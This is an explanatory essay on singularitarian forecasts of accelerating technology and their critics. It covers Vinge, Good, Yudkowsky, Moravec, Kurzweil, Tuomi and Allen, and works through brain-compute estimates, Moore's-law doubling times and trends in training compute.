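# Singularitarian expectations of accelerating technology and their critics among futurists

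## Who are the singularitarians, and what do they expect?

Singularitarians expect computers, whose power has grown exponentially for decades, to soon match and then exceed human intelligence. They expect this to accelerate every other kind of technology. Their critics, many of them also futurists, argue that computing is an exception and that food, energy, transport, medicine and construction improve far more slowly. The two camps have argued since the early 1990s on shared mailing lists, at conferences, in journals and on blogs.

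The singularity is the predicted period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and technology changes too fast to foresee, though authors differ on the details. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* describes a mathematical singularity as a point at which a function stops behaving predictably. Cosmologists use the term for black holes and the big bang, where an outside observer can get no further information. Futurists borrowed the word with both associations, runaway growth and a limit to what anyone can know, and much of the later confusion comes from combining the two.

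### Origins of the idea

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. He gave the remark one sentence among personal anecdotes, without a date or a mechanism. Because he was paraphrasing, it is unclear which of the two men chose the word.

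The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965, in a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

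Vinge gave the idea its present name. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel and then writing a 900-word piece about it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. His 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to an intelligence greater than ours: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend in large part on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and largely for that reason Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had already been promising this for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came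 before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected rapid change afterwards by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by asking "what if" questions. A machine that ran such simulations even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. He took von Neumann to have meant ordinary progress, but he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

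Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, or the critics who denied that machines could think might be right. Engineers would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever become aware. He thought people might remember such a period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

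The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He extended the argument from computers to technology as a whole in what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He predicts human-level machine intelligence (roughly, a machine that can do the intellectual work of a capable person across most fields) by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

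### Three claims under one word

By 2007, "singularity" stood for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had built up much of the movement, sorted them into three schools in an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school had a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, to which he assigned Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart, holds that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have lived through, while each technological advance speeds up later ones. The strong version of this claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

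The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence can lead to further improvements. The strong version of the claim compares this feedback to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only above a threshold. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.9, the process dies out, and one initial improvement leads to about ten in all, counting itself. If *k* is 1.1, each round is larger than the one before, and the fiftieth contains more than a hundred improvements for every one at the start. The argument does not require smooth growth, but it does require *k* to stay above one as the easy improvements run out. Whether *k* would do so is an empirical question, and the comparison with a chain reaction is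 not evidence either way.

Vinge's own thesis, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, is that people cannot predict what minds smarter than their own will do. To predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, for example, a person would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level. In the strong version of the thesis, the future after smarter minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the horizon thesis, which rules out predictions about that period. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion thesis, because machines that design machines would progress faster than the old trend. Kurzweil's books, which chart trends through the century, are the obvious target of this criticism.

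Of the three, only accelerating change depends on trends in computing. If transistor counts and computer prices stopped improving, its strong claim would lose its best evidence. An intelligence explosion requires a machine good enough at designing machines, however it was made, and the horizon requires only a mind that exceeds ours. Predicting when either event will happen, however, does rely on computing trends. Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the trend in hardware, although his thesis about unpredictability did not depend on it.

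The division also affects how much the critics' evidence shows. Slow progress in farming or construction is direct evidence against the claim that technology in general follows steep exponential curves. It is evidence against an intelligence explosion only if those fields slow the machines' own improvement, or if even highly intelligent machines could not speed those fields up. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a more recent restatement from the research organisation Forethought, includes physical industry in the feedback loop. It distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Software has the shortest delays, since a round of improvement means training a new model, and chip production has the longest, since it means building new factories.

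### From believers to activists

The movement grew out of a Californian circle of technological optimists, the Extropians. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, which survives in a copy adapted and updated by a reader, traces the group's name to *Extropy*, a magazine Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. The glossary More (2001) compiled for the group defines an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. The singularity was one of the group's many interests, along with freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers, and building machines atom by atom (nanotechnology).

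The Extropians also had a milder idea of the singularity than Vinge's. According to the Extropy Institute document, better technology supports more people, more people have more ideas, and progress speeds up until physical limits such as the speed of light slow it down. The singularity is the moment of fastest progress, in the steep middle of an S-curve (growth that starts out exponential and then levels off). The most common guess for when it would begin was about 2035, and the strongest argument for that timing was the trend in computers. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that nothing followed from this definition. That seems a little harsh, since the surviving text gives a cause for the acceleration and a reason for its end.

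The group's email list became the main place for argument. In September 1998 its members debated Vinge's version for about two weeks, and Vinge replied. The surviving posts, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), include one on whether people could understand posthumans at all.

The word "singularitarian" came from the same circle. In a message to the list, Yudkowsky (2001) credited it to Mark Plus, who in 1991 had used it to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". That definition required only belief, and Yudkowsky wanted something more demanding. In April 1999 he announced a separate mailing list that required approval for every subscription (*LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky 1999). One stated purpose was to bring poor enthusiasts together with "vaguely altruistic" internet tycoons so that each would learn from the other.

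Within a year, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a singularitarian in *The Singularitarian Principles* as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". A singularitarian must also treat the singularity as a natural event with a technological cause, whatever religious meaning they privately attach to it. They must seek it for everyone, which excludes anyone who hopes to become the first superhuman mind and leave everybody else behind. The definition allowed different views of what the singularity would be, including the view that it would be only an enormous acceleration of economic progress.

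These activists gained an organisation in July 2000, when the Singularity Institute was created. *The Plan to Singularity*, an earlier programme, set a target date of 2010 and argued that 2005 would be better, but a note on the document says the institute's creation made much of it obsolete. Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, at first wanted to hasten the singularity. Within months he began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to make it so. This led to the narrower modern sense of "singularitarian" as someone who works to bring the singularity about safely. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

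From 2006 to 2012 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford University. Later meetings took place in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The speakers often included doubters as well as believers, among them the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the economist Tyler Cowen.

Meanwhile, the meaning of the label broadened again. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil titled a chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and applied the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, adds that some writers use it for anyone who predicts a singularity, and that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".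 Few people wanted the name, according to Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014), an essay promoting the rival term "transhumanism". People still expected a singularity after the label fell out of use. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and described it as part of one continuing exponential with no single tipping point, which is much closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's wall across the future.

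### Doubling times and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period. If the yearly growth rate is *g*, written as a fraction, then after *t* years the quantity has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Setting that expression equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

At 2 percent growth a year, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.0198, or 35 years. A quantity that doubles every 18 months doubles a little over 13 times in 20 years and ends up about 10,000 times as large. Over the same 20 years, a quantity growing 2 percent a year increases by about half.

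| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Multiplied in 20 years by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 years | 1.2 |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.5 |
| 7 percent | 10 years | 3.9 |
| 41 percent | 2 years | about 1,000 |
| 59 percent | 18 months | about 10,000 |

Much of the dispute is about which row describes which technology. Every row shows exponential growth, so knowing that a field "improves exponentially" is of little use without knowing its doubling time.

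An exponential curve, however steep, also has no mathematical singularity, because its value is finite at every date. To reach infinity at a definite time *T*, a quantity has to follow something like 1/(*T* − *t*), where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, so infinitely many fit into twenty years. The Extropy Institute document mentions that a curve of this kind fits the dates of history's important events better than an exponential does, but it adds that people may simply remember recent events better than distant ones.

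The trend that singularitarians cite most often is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who did not believe in a singularity. The law describes a pattern in one industry's output that physics does not guarantee, and it concerns transistors rather than speed, price or intelligence, which can change at different rates. Clock speeds, for instance, doubled about every 18 months in the mid-1990s but later levelled off near 5 gigahertz, after which chip makers sought further gains by running several processors side by side. The choice of measure matters a good deal to anyone predicting the date of a singularity, because a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about ten times as much over 20 years as one that doubles every two years.

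## How does growth in computing power yield a date for human-level machines?

To get a date from the trend in hardware, a forecaster estimates how many operations per second the human brain performs, finds out how many a computer of some chosen price can perform today, and extends the trend in computing per dollar until the two figures meet. The forecaster then adds some years for the software. If *B* is the brain's capacity, *C* the capacity that the chosen sum buys today and *D* the doubling time, the hardware catches up after

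*D* × log₂(*B* / *C*) years.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this calculation in books published in 1988 and 1998, and Kurzweil used the same method in his 1999 and 2005 books. Their estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of up to 2,000, yet all four books predict that the necessary hardware will arrive between 2020 and about 2030.

### How much computing the brain does

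Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do part of the retina's job. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that factor to get 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the whole brain.

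The weakest step is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and estimated 10 trillion calculations per second. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per neuron, or per cubic centimetre, as the retina does.

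The 1998 figure also comes to only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His hardware estimate depended on very efficient programs, which nobody had written, to reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips processed chess moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

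Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10^16. According to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), three methods give estimates between 10^15 and 10^16: counting neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons), extrapolating from simulations of small parts of the brain, and comparing speech recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing.

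These methods could agree and still be wrong, because a mistake about what a single neuron does could affect more than one of them. Vinge reported in his 1993 essay that most participants at a workshop the year before had accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons were so capable that the hardware of the day might fall short by ten orders of magnitude. The majority's range ran from about 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 falls just inside it.

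### From capacity to a year

The forecaster must also choose a price for the computer. Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were already within a factor of a hundred of his target. He did not expect anyone to use such a machine to imitate one person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. Choosing a $1,000 machine instead of a $20 million one delays the forecast date by a little over 14 doublings, or about 21 years at a doubling time of 18 months.

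To measure the trend, Moravec compiled the cost of computation back to 1900. By his account, computing capacity per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

According to Moravec's article *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 Apple iBook cost $1,600 and executed a little over 500 MIPS, or roughly 310 MIPS for $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS at that price requires an increase by a factor of about 320,000, or a little over 18 doublings. The table gives the resulting year for different doubling times, along with the year if matching the brain required a hundred times as much computing.

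| Doubling time | $1,000 matches Moravec's brain | The brain needs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2024 |
| 18 months | 2026 | 2036 |
| 2 years | 2036 | 2049 |
| 3 years | 2054 | 2074 |

A hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power equals 6.6 doublings, which shifts the date by 10 years if the doubling time is 18 months and by about 13 years if it is two years. The doubling time matters more because it affects all 18 doublings. Increasing it from 18 months to three years delays the date by more than 25 years.

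Moravec's forecasts show both effects at once. In 1974 he put the brain at a trillion operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together enough chips in about ten years. By the time of *Mind Children* he no longer expected such a project, and he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later, in another book, he wanted ten times the capacity at a tenth of the price, which made the target 100 times harder, but his date hardly moved. Data from the 1990s had shown costs falling faster than before, which happened to offset the harder target. The agreement between the two books is therefore weak evidence for the date.

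Kurzweil used a much larger estimate of the brain's computing power and reached 2020 by assuming faster growth. In the 1999 book, he started with the roughly 2 billion connection calculations per second that $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could perform in 1997. Doubling that figure every year gives nearly 2 × 10^16 by 2020, after 23 doublings. The introduction to Kurzweil's *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (2003) repeats the conclusion that computers would exceed the brain's computing power by 2020. From the same starting point, doubling every 18 months gives a date of about 2032, and doubling every two years gives about 2044.

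### The allowance for software

Matching the brain's hardware does not by itself produce a machine that can think, so the forecasters also relied on judgement. Kurzweil allowed roughly another decade. He expected brain scanners to improve exponentially too, so that researchers could work out how each brain region works and copy its methods into software by the late 2020s. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue written to explain his 2005 book, he said that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "within a quarter century". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...". Moravec was more cautious. He expected the hardware in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date by which machines would start to rival human intelligence.

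| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Price of the machine | Hardware date | Human-level machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | |
| Moravec, 1998 to 1999 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | by 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $2,000 | 2020 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2020 | 2029 |

Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware because, he claimed, the performance of AI programs had improved at about the same pace as researchers' access to faster machines. At 1 MIPS a vision program could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and at 100 MIPS they could learn typefaces from examples, so engineers no longer had to design the letter detectors by hand. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field,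 disagreed. He thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Kurzweil's 2045 comes from extending the same curve further. In *The Singularity Is Near* he put the capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second (10 billion people at 10^16 each) and calculated that $1,000 would buy that much computing in the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would add a billion times that capacity every year, which he considered a large enough break to call the singularity. The curve has no special feature at that point, and choosing a factor of a million instead of a billion would have made the date seven or eight years earlier. Computing per dollar must also double every nine months to get from 10^16 for $1,000 in 2020 to 10^26 in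 2045, which is faster than in any period Moravec had recorded.

Other singularitarians expected a much shorter interval. Hutter quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, who supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that machines of human ability then take over the research. After two years the machines work twice as fast, so each further doubling takes half as long as the last, and the whole series fits into four years. This assumes that the research consists entirely of thinking and never waits for experiments or factories.

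### Why the dates seemed secure

If computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power has a small effect on the forecast date. At Kurzweil's twelve-month doubling time, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred changes the date by less than seven years. A singularitarian could therefore admit to knowing little about the brain and still feel fairly sure of the decade in which human-level machines will arrive.

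The trend had also continued despite many predictions that it would end. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers said that impurities, heat, radiation and interference between wires would prevent much further shrinking. Manufacturers solved these problems, often with techniques that had existed in laboratories for years, and progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, he expected them to be wrong too.

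In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compared the IBM 7094 he had shared with other students at MIT, which cost tens of millions of dollars and took up half a building, with a mobile phone that was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. That is a billionfold gain in computing per dollar in roughly forty years, or one doubling every 16 months. "We'll do it again in the next 25 years", he said, which would require a doubling every ten months.

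*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a similar extrapolation from 1904, when the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He extended it to human thought and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had good data on coal but no good reason to think that coal measured thought. Anyone who dates machine intelligence by operations per second needs a good reason to think that computing power measures intelligence.

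### Tuomi and the data on Moore's law

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi doubted that the trend was what people took it to be. Tuomi found that Moore had never proposed the famous 18-month doubling time. In 1965 Moore had written that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years and applied it to the most complex chips. Other people introduced the 18-month figure and extended the law from components to processing speed, then to whole computers and then to prices.

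Tuomi then compared the claims with the data. Transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Until the mid-1990s, the speed of Intel's processors, measured in MIPS, took somewhat more than three years to double. Economists who adjusted computer prices for quality had mostly found declines of 20 to 30 percent a year up to about 1990, also slower than halving every 18 months. Tuomi concluded that Moore's law had never accurately described the industry.

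Tuomi's own figures show that he overstated his case. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million about 29 years later, an average doubling time of just over two years. Transistor counts did grow slowly in some periods, but later chips made up for this, largely because Intel began to place memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Tuomi also miscalculated when he converted annual price declines of 20 and 30 percent into halving times of 45 and 32 months. The correct times are 37 and 23 months. His figures rule out a steady doubling every 18 months but are compatible with one every two to three years.

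That is still a serious objection when predicting the date of human-level machines. The economist Arnold Kling inferred from Tuomi's data that the doubling time is closer to three years, and observed that the difference matters a great deal for long-range predictions like Kurzweil's. In the iBook example, the longer doubling time moves the date from 2026 to 2054.

Futurists knew of the criticism. According to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003), the two men were due to debate it at that year's Accelerating Change conference. In *A slow down in Moore's law?*, Weisgerber (2004) recommended Tuomi's paper to the Extropians' email list, writing "Time to remind people again".

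Kurzweil responds to this kind of criticism that he does not depend on transistor counts. He had already written in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that his case did not rely merely on Moore's law. He tracks calculations per second per dollar, and he regards integrated circuits as the fifth technology to continue that trend, after four earlier ones, including relays and vacuum tubes. If chips stop improving, he expects a sixth to take over. He also maintains that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing, so an average over past decades would understate future growth.

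This answers Tuomi's findings about transistors better than his findings about price. Computing did improve exponentially for a long time by several measures. *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (Denning 2017), for instance, reports that the speeds of the fastest computers have grown exponentially since 1940. But Kurzweil's forecast depends on a doubling time of a year or less, and the price studies give little support for that pace, even during the boom of the late 1990s. One study that Tuomi cites found that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999, which halves them in 16 months. Another put the decline at about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, which halves them in nearly four years. Because economists could not agree on how to measure the trend, nobody could use it to predict a date to within a few years.

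### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves (2011) argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that human-level machines would not arrive by 2045 even if Kurzweil was right about all the hardware. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, was paying for a large programme of brain research at the time, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked with him.

According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves thought people could obtain the necessary software in three ways: understand the brain scientifically in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first would take far too long because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become steadily more complicated. In a passage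 that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that a computer has billions of identical transistors, while evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Kurzweil's timetable would require a "massive acceleration" of brain science, but they saw the work getting harder.

Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain without understanding it does not escape the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their analogy that a diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies. Anyone copying a brain must know which features to copy and how they change as the brain works. On building intelligence from scratch, they pointed to decades of AI programs that did well at one task but gave nonsensical answers outside it. Faster computers had made these programs quicker but not more general.

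Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was playing on, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the genome holds too little information to specify a separate design for every structure in the brain. Such a design would take trillions of bytes, whereas he estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of that for the brain. He concluded that most of the brain must consist of patterns repeated many times, and that a program of 25 million bytes is smaller than many that engineers already manage. He also denied that software stands still, citing a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000 and better processors for about 1,000.

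The argument from the genome shows that the instructions for growing a brain are short, but they may still be hard to understand, since a short program can produce behaviour that is very hard to work out from its text. The instructions also leave out what a person learns in twenty years of life. Progress on the benchmark, a single well-defined problem, is poor evidence about tasks that nobody yet knew how to define.

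Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued instead that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scans, where the objection about the bird still applies. But his general point, that engineers might obtain a working intelligence without a theory of intelligence, described what happened next better than Kurzweil's plan did.

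### Training instead of copying

From about 2012, engineers made rapid progress with large artificial neural networks without waiting for advances in neuroscience. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. To train one, engineers give it an example, measure the error in its output, and adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error. For a large language model, they repeat this over trillions of words, with the model predicting the next word each time. Engineers write the training procedure and the general layout of the network, but not the methods it ends up using, which they understand only in part.

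Moravec had anticipated much of this in his 1998 paper. He observed, as Kurzweil later did, that the genome is far too short to specify each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and he thought the brain consisted mostly of regular structures shaped by learning. He expected robots to acquire most of their abilities through learning too. Factories would run large sets of examples through computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in each robot, and copy the results into every robot they sold.

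Allen and Greaves were right that a scientific understanding of the brain would not come quickly, but AI progressed without one. They had listed creating intelligence from scratch as a possible route but underestimated it because the programs they knew, unlike trained networks, did not become more general as computers got faster. Kurzweil was right that more computing power would lead to more ability. His date may still turn out to be about right, but his reason for the nine years between 2020 and 2029 was mistaken, because engineers did not get their software by copying the brain region by region.

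Training also changes what a forecaster has to extrapolate. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but training one takes far more. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. A machine running at Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations per second, would have needed about a hundred years to do that, and one running at Kurzweil's estimate, 10^16, about a year. So knowing when $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of operations is little help in predicting when anyone can train a machine to use them. That depends on the most computing a single company can assemble, and Moravec had excluded expensive machines from his calculation because he thought nobody would use them this way.

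The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That is a doubling every five to six months, much faster than any version of Moore's law. Most of this growth came from higher spending. In 2023 Epoch AI had found that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every 2.1 years, or grew 39 percent a year. Its researchers estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Counted in doublings, cheaper computation accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in computing, and higher spending for more than half. The estimates cover different periods and do not multiply out exactly. Some of the remainder probably comes from chips that calculate with less precise numbers, which the price figure does not include.

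Algorithms improved as well. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, which supports Kurzweil's claim that software can improve exponentially too.

Singularitarians thus have a steeper curve than the one they started with, but that curve depends on how much companies are willing to pay. Spending that grows 2.4-fold a year increases more than 6,000 times in a decade, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost over $600 billion ten years later. Unless AI earns sums of that size, growth in training compute must eventually slow towards the pace at which chips and algorithms improve.

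## Is technology as a whole accelerating, as Kurzweil's law says?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil applied the law of accelerating returns to all technology, including computing, and to the evolution of life before people existed. According to the law, progress speeds up because people use the products of each stage to create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design faster ones. Success also attracts money, so a promising technology gets more resources.

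### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil agreed with his critics that no single method improves exponentially forever. Each method follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. Another method then takes over and begins its own S-curve, which he calls a paradigm shift. He expected flat silicon chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them. Fisher and Severini describe his picture as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, which together form a continuing exponential.

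Performance across such a chain of methods grows exponentially only if the methods keep delivering gains at a steady pace. Suppose each method improves performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, over 20 years and then gives way to the next. Performance then doubles every two years while the chain lasts. But if each method takes twice as long as the one before, the second needs 40 years for its thousandfold gain and the third needs 80, so growth keeps slowing even though every method has a successor. Kurzweil therefore needs a reason why replacements should keep their pace, in addition to a history of successful ones.

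He gave one for computing in a small mathematical model. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones. Each quantity then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially too, producing what he calls double exponential growth. (The solution he printed is slightly wrong, since its exponent rises only with the square of time, but his equations do give a double exponential.) The model assumes that improvements don't become harder to find, which a sceptic would dispute.

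Kurzweil supported the model with data on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He calculated that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000. The curve he fitted to these machines implies a doubling time of 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2020 and four months in 2100. Computing has since fallen behind that curve, if Epoch AI's estimate of a doubling every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips is right.

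His other examples in the essay were DNA sequencing, computer memory, the number of internet hosts, the capacity of wireless communication and the shrinking size of components, all of which are information technologies or closely related to them. He wrote that the law holds for "all of technology" but that people can measure it precisely in "information based technologies". Even if all these curves are accurate, they provide little evidence about farming or construction. For technology as a whole, he relied on a different quantity, the rate at which paradigm shifts occur.

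### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. From this he derived his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate (Kurzweil, 2005, *The Singularity Is Near*).

The sum is simple. By 2010 the rate has doubled, so ten years at that rate count as 20 years of progress. The next decade counts as 40, the one after as 80, and the tenth as 10,240, which gives a total of 20,460 years. This applies each decade's closing rate to the whole decade and so overstates the total. If the rate rises continuously, the total is

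(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

The same shortcut explains his remark that a century of progress would take only 25 years. With a continuous rise it would take 30.

The answer depends far more on the doubling time than on the choice of method, which changes it by less than half. If the rate of progress doubles every 20 years instead of every ten, the century brings about 900 years of progress. If it doubles every 50 years, the century brings a little over 200.

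The unit of progress matters just as much. If every doubling of computing power per dollar counts as the same amount of progress, Kurzweil's own fitted curve implies that computing would make about 200 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the year 2000's rate. That is a hundredth of his figure of 20,000 years. The growth rate on that curve rises only 3.4-fold in a century, while his rate of paradigm shifts rises about a thousandfold. His figure therefore depends on his judgement of what counts as a paradigm shift and how often one occurs.

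Kurzweil also wrote that people would make the next 20 years' worth of progress in 14 years, by 2014, and the same amount again in seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues this series and finds that it quickly becomes absurd. If every step took half as long as the last, progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, the successive steps take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These steps keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

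### Growth with and without a singularity

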